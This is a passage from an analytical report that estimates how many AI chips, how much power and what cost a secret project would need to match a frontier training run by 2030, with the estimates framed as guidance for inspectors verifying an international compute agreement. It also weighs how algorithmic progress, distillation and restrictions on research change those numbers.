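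Closing a small gap in loss can take a lot of extra training. In NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter comparison, MXFP4 ended with a loss 2.5% above BF16, one percentage point worse than NVFP4, and needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4. At the same rate, closing a gap of 0.4% would take about 13% more training. The extra training is necessary only if a party wants an equally good model, rather than just the same number of operations. Such a party could avoid much of it by finishing the run in BF16, which NVIDIA found reduces the gap.

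### Why doubling the peak does not double the speed

On most recent chips, FP4 has twice the dense peak speed of FP8, but only for the multiplications that can use it. Suppose part of a training run takes 100 seconds in FP8, with 60 spent on linear layers and 40 on attention, memory-bound steps and communication. If one-sixth of the linear-layer work is too sensitive for FP4, the switch affects only 50 of the 100 seconds.

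| Part of the work | In FP8 | With FP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layers that can use FP4 | 50 s | 25 s |
| Sensitive linear layers, kept in FP8 | 10 s | 10 s |
| Everything else | 40 s | 40 s |
| Total | 100 s | 75 s |

Moving from FP8 to FP4 doubles peak speed but makes training only 1.33 times as fast, so a utilisation of 35% falls to 23%. Even if FP4 arithmetic took no time, the work would still take 50 seconds.

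The gain also depends on the format of the sensitive layers. Keeping them in BF16, as NVIDIA did in its tests, doubles their time on a Blackwell to 20 seconds and reduces the gain to 1.18. On a Rubin, which is more than four times slower in BF16 than in FP8, those layers would take about 44 seconds, and the whole job would be slower than in FP8. A party training on Rubins would have to get the sensitive layers to work in FP8 to benefit from FP4.

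Published measurements compare FP4 with BF16 rather than with FP8. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that NVFP4, run with NVIDIA's standard software, made training a 4-billion-parameter model about 20% faster. Hu measured 18,800 tokens a second per chip in BF16, 27,600 with the standard NVFP4 software and 37,900 with his fastest custom code. The method in the worked example can convert these results into a gain over FP8. It assumes that a fixed share of the work speeds up in proportion to the chip's peak speed. On a standard Blackwell, the peak speed is four times as high in FP4 as in BF16, and twice as high in FP8 as in BF16.

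| Measurement | Speed relative to BF16 | Implied speed relative to FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| *Dory1.0-4B*, standard software | 1.2 | 1.07 |
| Hu, standard software | 1.47 | 1.16 |
| Hu, fastest custom code | 2.02 | 1.34 |

If the chips were Blackwell Ultras, whose FP4 peak is six times their BF16 peak, the last figure would be 1.4. All three figures come from small models, whose training time may be divided differently from a frontier model's.

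### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model has to write long answers before it can learn from them. It writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read all the active parameters from memory. With one byte per parameter, the chip does two operations for every byte it reads, but an H100 would have to do about 590 per byte to reach its FP8 peak. Writing one answer at a time would therefore use about 0.3% of the chip's peak speed.

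Writing many answers at once helps, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. An H100 would need to write about 300 answers in parallel to reach its peak speed, and a Rubin about 450. In practice, the chip must also keep a record of each answer's preceding text in memory and read each record separately. Mixture-of-experts models need even more answers at once, since each expert handles only some of the tokens.

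Reflection trained Beam by reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for about four weeks. For each chip updating the model, 3.9 to 5.4 others generated answers. Reinforcement learning took more than twice as many chip-days as pretraining. Reflection does not report utilisation for this stage.

The November round of MLPerf included a reinforcement learning test for the first time. In that test, Rubin was only 1.4 times as fast as Blackwell Ultra, although its memory is about 2.4 times as fast and its FP8 peak is 3.5 times as high. Good scheduling can at least keep the learning chips busy. Google reports that on 640 of its own chips, the learning chips waited for new answers less than 3% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how much of their peak the chips writing the answers achieved.

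A run with a lot of reinforcement learning could therefore need many more chips than its FLOP total suggests. If half of the operations were in reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and half in pretraining at 35%, average utilisation would be under 16%, and the run would need more than twice as many chips as it would at 35% throughout. The 10% is illustrative, because no developer seems to have published a measurement for a large run.

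### When memory or slow links set the minimum

Memory capacity sets the minimum stock only when the formula gives a very small number of chips. During training, each parameter typically needs 16 bytes for its 32-bit master copy, its proposed change and two running averages that guide the updates. A model with ten trillion parameters would need 160 trillion bytes, which would fill about 560 chips with Rubin's 288 gigabytes each, before counting intermediate results. A 30-day run at the published target needs far more chips than that, but for a year-long run the formula gives only about 520 of the middle-case 2030 chips. If those chips had no more memory than a Rubin, memory would set the minimum.

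Slow links can slow training when a party splits its chips between sites. The updates to a trillion-parameter model take up two trillion bytes in a 16-bit format, and sending them over a link of 100 billion bits a second takes 160 seconds. If the sites had to send updates after every training step, they would spend most of their time waiting, and adding chips at each site would hardly speed up training.

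Sites can compress their updates and exchange them less often. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, was trained this way, with about 20 copies exchanging updates every 30 steps. That run was far smaller than a frontier run, and a model may learn less from each operation when its copies drift apart between exchanges, which would raise C rather than lower U. The 30% penalty that Scher and Thiergart consider is a reasonable placeholder, but nobody has published a measurement at frontier scale.

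### Defended ranges

For FP8 pretraining at a single site, a utilisation of 20–50%, including time lost to stoppages, is defensible. DeepSeek-V3 and the first Rubin results fall just below 20%, but the DeepSeek run is from 2024 and Rubin's software is new. The upper figure of 50% is higher than any whole-run figure in the table. It allows for further software gains like the one NVIDIA made on Blackwell Ultra, and it matches the assumption that Scher and colleagues call optimistic.

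The reference value of 35% is still usable, although it favours the secret project more than it first appeared to. Meta achieved it in BF16, and no published FP8 run has matched it with stoppages included. Overestimating utilisation is the safer error for an inspector, because higher utilisation gives a smaller minimum stock. Utilisation in a run dominated by reinforcement learning could fall well below 20%.

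The real gain from FP4 over FP8 is probably a factor of 1.0 to 1.4, with a middle value of 1.2. The lower end covers a party that can't make FP4 work or loses the gain to extra training. An analyst can include FP4 in the formula by multiplying the FP8 peak by 1.2. Using Rubin's FP4 peak with 35% utilisation would assume a gain of 2, which none of the measurements supports.

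## Calculating the minimum stock for 2026 to 2030

The worked example uses NVIDIA's Rubin and a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the published target from "How much computation today's frontier run takes". The chip speeds come from "Reading the announced roadmaps of Nvidia, AMD and others" and "Extending chip performance to 2030", and the 35% utilisation comes from "How much of the stated speed training achieves".

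1. One Rubin has a dense FP8 peak of 1.75 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. At 35% utilisation it does 6.125 × 10¹⁵ useful FLOP each second.
2. Over 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, it completes 1.59 × 10²² FLOP.
3. Dividing 5 × 10²⁶ by the result of the second step gives about 31,500 packages.

Dividing the number of H100s needed by a chip's speed relative to an H100 gives the same answer. The run needs 278,500 H100s, and a Rubin is 8.84 times as fast, so the run needs 278,500 / 8.84 ≈ 31,500 Rubins. The table applies this method to each chip, always in FP8 and for a 30-day run.

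| Package | FP8 dense peak (petaFLOP/s) | H100-equivalents each | Packages for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Packages for 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 1.98 | 1 | 280,000 | 2.8 million |
| NVIDIA Blackwell, in racks | 5 | 2.5 | 110,000 | 1.1 million |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 17.5 | 8.8 | 31,500 | 315,000 |
| AMD MI455X | 20 | 10 | 28,000 | 280,000 |
| Rubin Ultra with two dies, as reported | 17.5 | 8.8 | 31,500 | 315,000 |
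| Rubin Ultra with four dies, as announced | 34.7 | 17.5 | 16,000 | 160,000 |
| 2030 chip, low case | 35 | 18 | 16,000 | 160,000 |
| 2030 chip, middle case | 87 | 44 | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 2030 chip, high case | 142 | 72 | 3,900 | 39,000 |

In the middle case, a party in 2030 would need 1/44 as many packages as a party using H100s. The extrapolated target requires ten times as many packages of any given chip, which cancels much of that gain. All these figures are for a party that repeats every operation, so they exclude the savings discussed in "When better methods reduce the computation needed".

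Some sites planned with 2026 chips are about this large. The Japanese project with 27,500 Rubins could complete the published target in 34 days. NVIDIA's 100-megawatt reference site, with 40,000 Rubins, could do it in 24 days. The extrapolated target would take that site almost eight months.

### From 2027 to 2030

The next table shows the stock for the published target in each year, assuming the best available chip improves smoothly after 2027 at the rate given for each case. Real chips arrive in steps, so the actual number would stay level for a year or two and then drop.

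| Year | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 16,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| 2028 | 16,000 | 12,000 | 9,900 |
| 2029 | 16,000 | 8,600 | 6,200 |
| 2030 | 16,000 | 6,300 | 3,900 |

All three columns start from the four-die Rubin Ultra, which NVIDIA has reportedly cancelled. According to *Nvidia Rubin Ultra*, two rounds of prototypes failed to work, and the chip was missing from the roadmap that NVIDIA showed in June 2026.

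If the two-die version is the best NVIDIA chip of 2027, the minimum stock for that year is 31,500 packages, the same as for Rubin. The stock would then fall to about 12,500 by 2030 if package speed grew 1.36-fold a year, or to about 7,700 if it grew 1.6-fold. An inspector who wants a margin of safety should still plan for the smaller numbers in the table, since another maker could build a package as fast as the original Rubin Ultra.

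For a stock of mixed generations, the simplest method is to add up H100-equivalents until they reach 278,500. For example, 10,000 Rubins from 2026 provide about 88,000, and 4,300 middle-case chips from 2030 would supply the rest. This sum is valid only if the party divides the work in proportion to each chip's speed. If every chip got an equal share, the fast ones would spend most of their time waiting for the slow ones.

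Matching the largest run of 2030 would take far more chips. Even at the slowest growth rate considered earlier, which leads to a run of 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a party would need to run about 890,000 middle-case packages for 30 days. That is more than three times the number of H100s needed for the published target.

### Which durations count as weeks

The minimum stock depends heavily on how many weeks the run takes, and discussions of secret training often say only that it could finish "within weeks". The table shows the published target at four durations. The 30-day figures above fall between the second and third columns, very close to the four-week column.

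| Package | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 600,000 | 300,000 | 150,000 | 92,000 |
| Rubin | 67,000 | 34,000 | 17,000 | 10,000 |
| 2030, low case | 34,000 | 17,000 | 8,400 | 5,200 |
| 2030, middle case | 14,000 | 6,800 | 3,400 | 2,100 |
| 2030, high case | 8,300 | 4,200 | 2,100 | 1,300 |

Most people would call thirteen weeks three months, so a claim that 2,100 chips could repeat the run "in weeks" would mislead readers if it relied on the last column for the middle case. Two weeks fits the phrase but leaves almost no room for faults. Losing three days to one would use up a fifth of the time, and the larger stock needed for a two-week run would also break down more often.

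Four to eight weeks is the most sensible meaning. A run of that length could finish between inspections held every few months, and it leaves a team time to recover from ordinary failures.

The duration must also cover every stage that C includes. Pretraining and reinforcement learning for Reflection's Beam model took about seven weeks in total. If a party has to run these stages one after the other, each gets only part of the 30 days. Assembling the cluster, testing the software and running trials take additional time.

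### Racks and electricity

A chip's maximum power understates what a site draws, because the servers also contain ordinary processors, network equipment and fans. An H100 alone draws up to 700 W. Epoch AI estimates 1,275 W with the chip's share of the server, and adds 14% for the other computing equipment in the building, for a total of 1,453 W. At that rate, 280,000 H100s draw about 400 MW. Assuming 1 kW per chip would give only 280 MW.

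For the GB200, the same method gives 2,090 W, or 1.74 times the chip's maximum power. Epoch AI also uses this ratio for Google's chips, and it is extended in the table to Rubin and the two faster 2030 cases. The maximum power of the 2030 chips is estimated by assuming that efficiency keeps improving by 34–40% a year.

| Package | Packages for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Servers or racks | Power per package | Total power |
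|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 280,000 | 35,000 servers of 8 | 1.5 kW | 400 MW |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 110,000 | 1,530 racks of 72 | 2.1 kW | 230 MW |
| Rubin | 31,500 | 440 racks of 72 | 3.1 kW | 99 MW |
| Rubin Ultra with four dies | 16,000 | 111 racks of 144 | 4.8 kW | 75 MW |
| 2030, middle case | 6,300 | 44 racks of 144 | 4.0–4.9 kW | 25–31 MW |
| 2030, high case | 3,900 | 27 racks of 144 | 6.6–7.8 kW | 25–31 MW |

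The Rubin figure may be too high. NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site averages 2.5 kW per package, including cooling, and at that rate the stock would need only 79 MW. NVIDIA may be assuming that the chips rarely all draw maximum power at once.

The Rubin Ultra figure is based on a rack power of 600 kW, which Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, gave at the company's GTC conference in 2025. Data Center Dynamics quotes him. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU* gives the same figure, but from the same speech, so it is not a second source. At 4.2 kW per package, the stock would draw about 66 MW, or 75 MW with Epoch AI's 14% added for other equipment.

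That rack holds 144 packages, although *Nvidia Rubin Ultra* lists 288. heise online's *Kyber Rack* reports NVIDIA's own speeds as 100 petaFLOP/s in FP4 for one package and 15 exaFLOP/s for the whole rack. Dividing the rack's speed by the package's gives 150, which is consistent with 144 after rounding but not with 288.

Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, describe a redesigned rack with 36 trays of four packages instead of the original 72 trays of two, which keeps the total at 144 packages. They expect NVIDIA to change the design again for Rubin Ultra, so the rack behind the 600 kW figure may never ship in that form.

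From the H100 to the announced Rubin Ultra, the number of packages falls more than 17-fold, but the power falls only about fivefold. Each new package draws much more electricity than an H100, so the site shrinks less than the number of packages does. In the middle case, the number of packages falls 44-fold and the power about 14-fold.

The middle and high cases draw the same total power because they assume the same efficiency. A faster package does more work but uses proportionally more electricity. High-case chips would be hard to pack 144 to a rack, since each rack would draw 800–1,000 kW. If efficiency improved by only 20% a year after Rubin, either stock would need about 48 MW.

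Power scales with the number of packages, so a longer run also needs a smaller electricity supply. Over 13 weeks, the middle-case stock would fill 15 racks and draw 8–10 MW. The total energy remains roughly 20 gigawatt-hours. For the extrapolated target, the rack and power figures are ten times higher, and the middle-case site would draw 250–310 MW for a 30-day run. Cooling would add about a tenth to the power draw at an efficient site. The section "Comparing the estimate with the chips that could be hidden" covers whether outsiders would notice a site of this size.

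### What the hardware might cost

Cost estimates for this hardware are much weaker than estimates of its power. NVIDIA's product page lists no price for a Rubin rack and refers buyers to the sales department. The company earned nearly $20 billion from Rubin in its first quarter of production, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026), but the price of a package can't be calculated from revenue without the number sold.

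The cost of the H100s can be roughly estimated from an older figure. Berg and Ho put the chip's performance in 2025 at 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar in a 16-bit format. Its dense peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s, which implies a price of about $45,000 per chip, so the 280,000 H100s would cost about $12.5 billion.

Berg and Ho assume that performance per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year. After five years at that rate, an equivalent stock would cost about $3.4 billion in 2030, or $530,000 for each middle-case package. The actual cost could be much lower, because their calculation starts from 16-bit speed and chips have recently improved much faster in FP8. It could be higher if shortages continue. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs have led NVIDIA to revise its pricing for the 2028 financial year.

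Rental prices give a lower figure because the customer pays only for the time used. The run takes about 200 million H100-hours. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid an effective $1.95 per H100-equivalent hour in 2024, with a range of $1.50 to $2.50. Across that range, the run would cost $300–500 million.

Rents have since risen. Observer reports that some customers renewing leases on NVIDIA's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, agreed to pay as much as twice their original rate. At twice the 2024 price, the run would cost almost $800 million. A secret project would more likely have to own its chips, so the purchase cost is a better guide, but the estimate for 2030 is no more precise than "billions of dollars".

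The extrapolated target would multiply that by ten. At the same assumed prices, its stock would cost about $34 billion in 2030. Few companies could spend that much on one secret project, although a large state could.

### Checking someone else's estimate

Most wrong estimates of a minimum stock use the correct formula with an incorrect input. The table shows how typical mistakes would change the Rubin estimate, which should be 31,500 packages.

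| What to check | Mistake | Resulting number of Rubins |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Reading H100-equivalents as packages | 280,000 |
| Dense peak | Halving NVIDIA's FP8 figure, although it is already dense | 63,000 |
| Package count | Dividing the rack's speed by its 144 dies | 63,000 |
| Number format | Using the 50 petaFLOP/s that NVIDIA lists for FP4 inference | 11,000 |
| Utilisation | Assuming that every chip reaches its full peak | 11,000 |
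| Total time | Allowing 90 days for a run described as a month long | 10,500 |

Mistakes can also combine. Someone who used the FP4 inference speed and assumed full utilisation would get 3,900 Rubins, which is too low by a factor of eight. The result would look plausible because 3,900 is the right answer for the fastest 2030 chip.

The unit comes first, because every other check depends on it. An estimate in H100-equivalents should also specify whether it compares chips at 8-bit or 16-bit precision. The dense peak is usually in the chip maker's footnotes. Figures that assume sparsity are safe to ignore for training. SemiAnalysis notes that programmers hardly used sparsity, since forcing half of the values to zero made models less accurate.

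The last step is to multiply the inputs again and compare the result with the published one. Berg and Ho's estimate for a US national project is a good test because they publish most of their inputs. They expect such a project to have about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and calculate that these could perform "around 3e29 FLOP" in 100 days.

The estimate of 27 million is in H100-equivalents, so 3.1 million Rubins or 10.7 million GB200s would do the same work. A footnote shows that a related calculation uses FP8, since it doubles the H100's 16-bit speed, and assumes 40% utilisation. The speed almost certainly excludes sparsity, because the speed per dollar would otherwise imply a price of $90,000 per H100 instead of $45,000.

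One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds. The total is therefore

27,000,000 × (1.979 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × 8,640,000 = 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP

This is only about 60% of the 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP that they give for this stock. Reaching their figure would take 65% utilisation, well above anything measured in a large run. Their headline estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP agrees with the check, so it is the better figure to use. They also separately estimate 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP from the project's budget. That arithmetic is correct, and the result corresponds to about 17 million H100-equivalents.

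The paper's estimate of 27 million H100-equivalents allows more time and assumes higher utilisation than the tables above. On the tables' basis of 30 days at 35% utilisation, the project would need about 103 million H100-equivalents to do the same work.

Electricity use provides a second check on Berg and Ho's estimate. They calculate that the project would need 7.4 GW, or 274 W per H100-equivalent. A GB200 uses about 830 W per H100-equivalent, and a Rubin uses about 280 W even by NVIDIA's low figure for a whole site. Nearly all the chips would therefore have to be as efficient as Rubin, although Berg and Ho's total also includes chips bought in earlier years. If all the chips were GB200s, the computing equipment would draw about 22 GW.

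Their assumptions for the power figure include the same 40% utilisation. If they scaled the power by that percentage, this would explain part of the gap. A chip that does 40% of its peak arithmetic still draws far more than 40% of its maximum power, because its memory and network links stay active while the arithmetic units are idle.

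## When better methods reduce the computation needed

The 6,300 packages in the middle case for 2030 would repeat all 5 × 10²⁶ operations of the target run. A party that only wanted a model as good as Grok 4 could skip many of those operations, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although better training data probably accounts for much of it.

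For an agreement that aims to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach, matching a model matters more than repeating its training run. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes how falling computation requirements force governments to keep lowering the limit on training computation and eventually let developers train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor. If the requirement falls 3-fold a year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP has to drop to 1.2 × 10²² FLOP within four years to rule out the same models. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the computation needed for a violation shrinks, searches for hidden chips will stop working before other kinds of enforcement do.

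### Estimates of the yearly saving

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed more than 200 results on two tests of text prediction from 2012 to 2023. It found that the pretraining computation needed for a given result halved about every eight months, roughly a 3-fold reduction each year. The 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly reduction of between 1.8- and 5.3-fold. The data predate reasoning models and exclude post-training.

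Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability. They assume that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation:

capability = k × ln(computation) + b

Here k measures how much capability increases with extra computation, and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

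That estimate depends heavily on k, which comes from only twelve models made by one company. The estimate is 4-fold using Llama 2 alone and 20-fold using Llama 3.1 alone. With the confidence intervals included, it ranges from 1-fold, meaning no progress, to 50-fold.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes a more direct approach. It comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also produced Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the post tracks the smallest training run that had reached that score by each date between 2023 and 2025. The median reduction in computation across scores is 16-fold a year. An average weighted by the author's judgement is 57-fold, rounded up to 60 in the title. After considering other evidence, the author estimates about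 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Catch-up means reaching a level that another developer has already reached. It can be faster than progress at the frontier, since followers know the goal is achievable and can learn from the earlier model. Matching Grok 4 in 2030 would be catch-up, so the catch-up rate is the right quantity to use for a fixed target, even though its measurement is noisy.

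*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, the full version of the post, includes data on the target itself, Grok 4. Grok 4 appears to be the first model in the data to score at least 65 on the index, in July 2025. That September, DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 after an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/130 of the estimate for Grok 4. The comparison somewhat favors DeepSeek, because the recorded figures mostly omit post-training, which made up an unusually large part of Grok 4's run.

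Work from 2026 has not narrowed the range much. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter post surveying the evidence, gives its author's best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's estimate of 2- to 6-fold, and *The Closing Window* cites estimates from 3- to 60-fold.

In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adopted a rate of 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. This is how fast the price of getting a fixed score on science questions from openly available models fell, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The rate measures the cost of using a model rather than training one, so it can't go directly into the formula for the minimum chip stock.

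### Four years of compounding

The table applies each central rate to the published target for four years, from late 2026 to late 2030. The last column assumes the middle-case chip and the usual 30 days. If one package could finish sooner, the column shows how long it would take.

| Yearly reduction | Source of the rate | Reduction over four years | FLOP needed | Middle-case packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
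| None (same run) | – | 1 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 6,300 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 81 | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 78 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 1,300 | 3.9 × 10²³ | 5 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 10,000 | 5 × 10²² | 1, for 19 days |
| 16-fold | MIRI Technical Governance Team, median | 66,000 | 7.6 × 10²¹ | 1, for 3 days |
| 60-fold | MIRI Technical Governance Team, weighted average | 13 million | 3.9 × 10¹⁹ | 1, for 21 minutes |

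The extrapolated target needs 780 packages at the 3-fold rate and 49 at the 6-fold rate. Both targets could need fewer. xAI released Grok 4 about 17 months before the table's starting point, so counting progress from its release would reduce the 78 packages to about 16.

The 3-fold result is easy to believe because it requires slightly more computation than Scher and colleagues list for OpenAI's 2025 model gpt-oss-120B, and more than DeepSeek used to reach Grok 4's level on the index.

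The 6-fold result is harder to accept, because 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP is close to what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. But some informed people expected developers to need even less by now, at least for the same benchmark score. The MIRI post predicted that by 29 September 2026 someone would reach a score of 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. A critic who thought the post's rates were too high still predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP. That date has passed, but apparently nobody has published whether either prediction was right.

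If efficiency improves 10-fold a year or more, the result falls below one package, which is too small to believe. In the 60-fold case, the whole run could be training a 570-million-parameter model on 11 billion tokens, and a model that small could hardly store as much knowledge as Grok 4. Epoch AI raises a similar doubt about its own best guess. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10-fold a year would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency between two models with fairly similar designs.

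Tens of packages is therefore a reasonable estimate for matching Grok 4 in 2030. Single digits would require the 6-fold rate to last four more years and models with equal benchmark scores to be equally capable. A result below one package comes from extending a short trend too far.

A party with the full 6,300 packages could instead use better methods to build a much stronger model. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods raise a model's score on their capability scale by about 0.3 points a year when computation stays fixed. Over four years, that would add about 1.2 points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

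### Whether the savings depend on scale

Some of the measured progress may come from larger training runs rather than new methods. Suppose a new design is 3 times as efficient as the old one in small runs and 30 times as efficient in large ones. Developers adopt it, then spend seven years moving from small runs to large ones without changing anything else. A study that compares their models with the old design will show a further 10-fold gain in efficiency over those seven years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) uses an example like this to argue that the 3-fold estimate is mostly an artefact.

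In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without various improvements and measured how much computation each one saved. Most of the changes saved less than half the computation, and the proportion saved was about the same at every size tested. The exception was the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It was 7.9 times as efficient as its predecessor, the LSTM, at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level.

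They estimate that 88% of the gains up to 2023, measured logarithmically, came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the Transformer and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. For small runs, they estimate that all improvements from 2012 to 2023 together reduced the computation needed by less than 100-fold, compared with the 2024 study's total of 22,000-fold for the same period.

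A secret project in 2030 would already use a Transformer and the right balance of data, so it could not gain from either change again. Epoch AI calculates from these findings that the computation needed falls 2.23-fold a year for runs of around 10²³ FLOP. Over four years it would fall about 25-fold, and the middle-case stock would be about 260 packages instead of 78.

A separate check also points to slower progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that a programmer can now match GPT-2 for about $73, roughly 1/600 of what it cost to train seven years earlier. The author, who has no experience of training language models, suggests that cheaper hardware might explain a factor of 6. The remaining factor of 100 over seven years equals 1.9-fold a year, and better data accounts for the largest part of it.

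These rates may well be too low. Gundlach and colleagues' largest runs used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and they extrapolated the results to 10²³, a hundred thousand times as much. They also left out post-training and did not test better data themselves. Epoch AI adds that models improved over the past year without much growth in training computation, which is hard to explain if most progress comes from scale.

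Limits on computation could also change what researchers work on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their runs kept growing. If they faced a long-term limit, they might get better at small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. An agreement that froze the size of training runs could therefore encourage the better small-run methods that a secret project needs.

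### Whether equal scores mean equal ability

Two models with the same benchmark score can differ in ways that matter to an agreement. Developers may tune newer models for well-known tests, and test questions sometimes end up in training data. The index in the MIRI post also includes tasks that require using software tools, and almost nobody trained models to do that in 2023. Older models therefore score badly, and progress appears greater than it would on other tests.

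The critic who made the rival prediction raised several of these points in the discussion below the post, but agreed that 3-fold a year is too low for catch-up. Epoch AI's author thinks estimates should be only slightly lower to account for overfitting to tests, because some of a model's improvement usually carries over to other tasks.

Extra computation when the model is used also offsets some of the saving in training. The MIRI post compares two of Alibaba's Qwen models released 7.5 months apart. The newer one took about a tenth of the training computation and performed better, but it cost more to run because it wrote many more tokens before answering. The author does not consider this a serious problem, since the absolute cost is usually small, and cites a study in which AI systems developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The extra computation would matter more to a secret project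 that wanted to run thousands of copies of its model, because it would need hidden chips for that work too.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a better one, called the teacher, and can greatly reduce the computation needed. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT, an early language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with only 3% of the computation used to train the teacher. Estimates of training computation usually leave out the teacher, so distillation looks like an efficiency gain even though someone had to train the larger model first.

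Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew were distilled, but developers often do not disclose whether they used distillation. The MIRI post includes distilled models, on the grounds that future developers will normally be able to learn from existing models.

For a fixed target, the MIRI post's approach makes more sense. A party trying to match Grok 4 in 2030 could train on the answers of any model at least as good, if it could obtain enough of them. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would keep existing models in service, so those answers would still be available. A party that had a suitable model's parameters would not need to train a model.

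Distillation is much less useful for surpassing every existing model, because no stronger teacher model exists. An inspector worried about a secret project with that aim should therefore assume that the computation needed falls more slowly than the catch-up estimates suggest.

### Access to the newest methods

A project working in secret may not know the best developers' methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the computation needed to reach a given capability varies by up to 61-fold because of technologies specific to individual developers. Improvements shared by all developers reduced that computation by only 7.5-fold over the whole period studied. The paper concludes that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume. If a secret project were ten times less efficient than in the 3-fold case, it would need 780 packages instead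 of 78.

Grok 4 is fairly easy to match, though. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5, released about a month later, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the computation. A party with OpenAI's 2025 methods would need about 1,300 middle-case packages rather than 6,300, even without later progress.

The same critic suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B had inflated the MIRI estimate because xAI and Meta had used extra computation to make up for inefficient methods. When the author reran the analysis without those two models, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold. The critic then withdrew the claim that the models accounted for the result.

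### Restricting research as well as chips

Scher and colleagues would prohibit some AI research as well as large training runs. They argue that if the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling 3-fold a year, ordinary consumer computers will eventually be dangerous. They also worry about sudden jumps, which could undermine an agreement with little warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computation needed 7.2-fold, about two years of normal progress.

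The table shows how much a slowdown would matter for the published target in 2030. Four years would bring two years' worth of normal progress at half the normal pace, and about five months' worth at a tenth.

| Yearly reduction without restrictions | Packages at normal pace | At half the pace | At a tenth of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 78 | 700 | 4,100 |
| 6-fold | 5 | 180 | 3,100 |
| 10-fold | Under 1 | 63 | 2,500 |

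People disagree about how much an agreement could slow progress. Scher (2026) guesses in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its previous level if governments made the research illegal, but calls the figure speculative. Progress might fall by less than effort, because researchers who carried on could concentrate on the most promising ideas.

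The argument that a ban would be effective relies on how few people can do this research and how much computation they need. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to monitor. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them on larger clusters, which are easier to detect. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, stopping large runs would slow progress even without a ban on research.

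The main argument against relying on a ban is that much useful research needs very little hardware. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had produced about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. AI systems may also take over much of the research, and they are easier to copy and harder to detect than human experts. But Scher expects fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring AI systems closely than to monitoring people.

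A ban would also come too late for methods that are already public. Even if methods improved no further, repeating DeepSeek's September 2025 run, which matched Grok 4 on the index, would take about 48 middle-case packages in 2030.

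## Which assumptions move the estimate most

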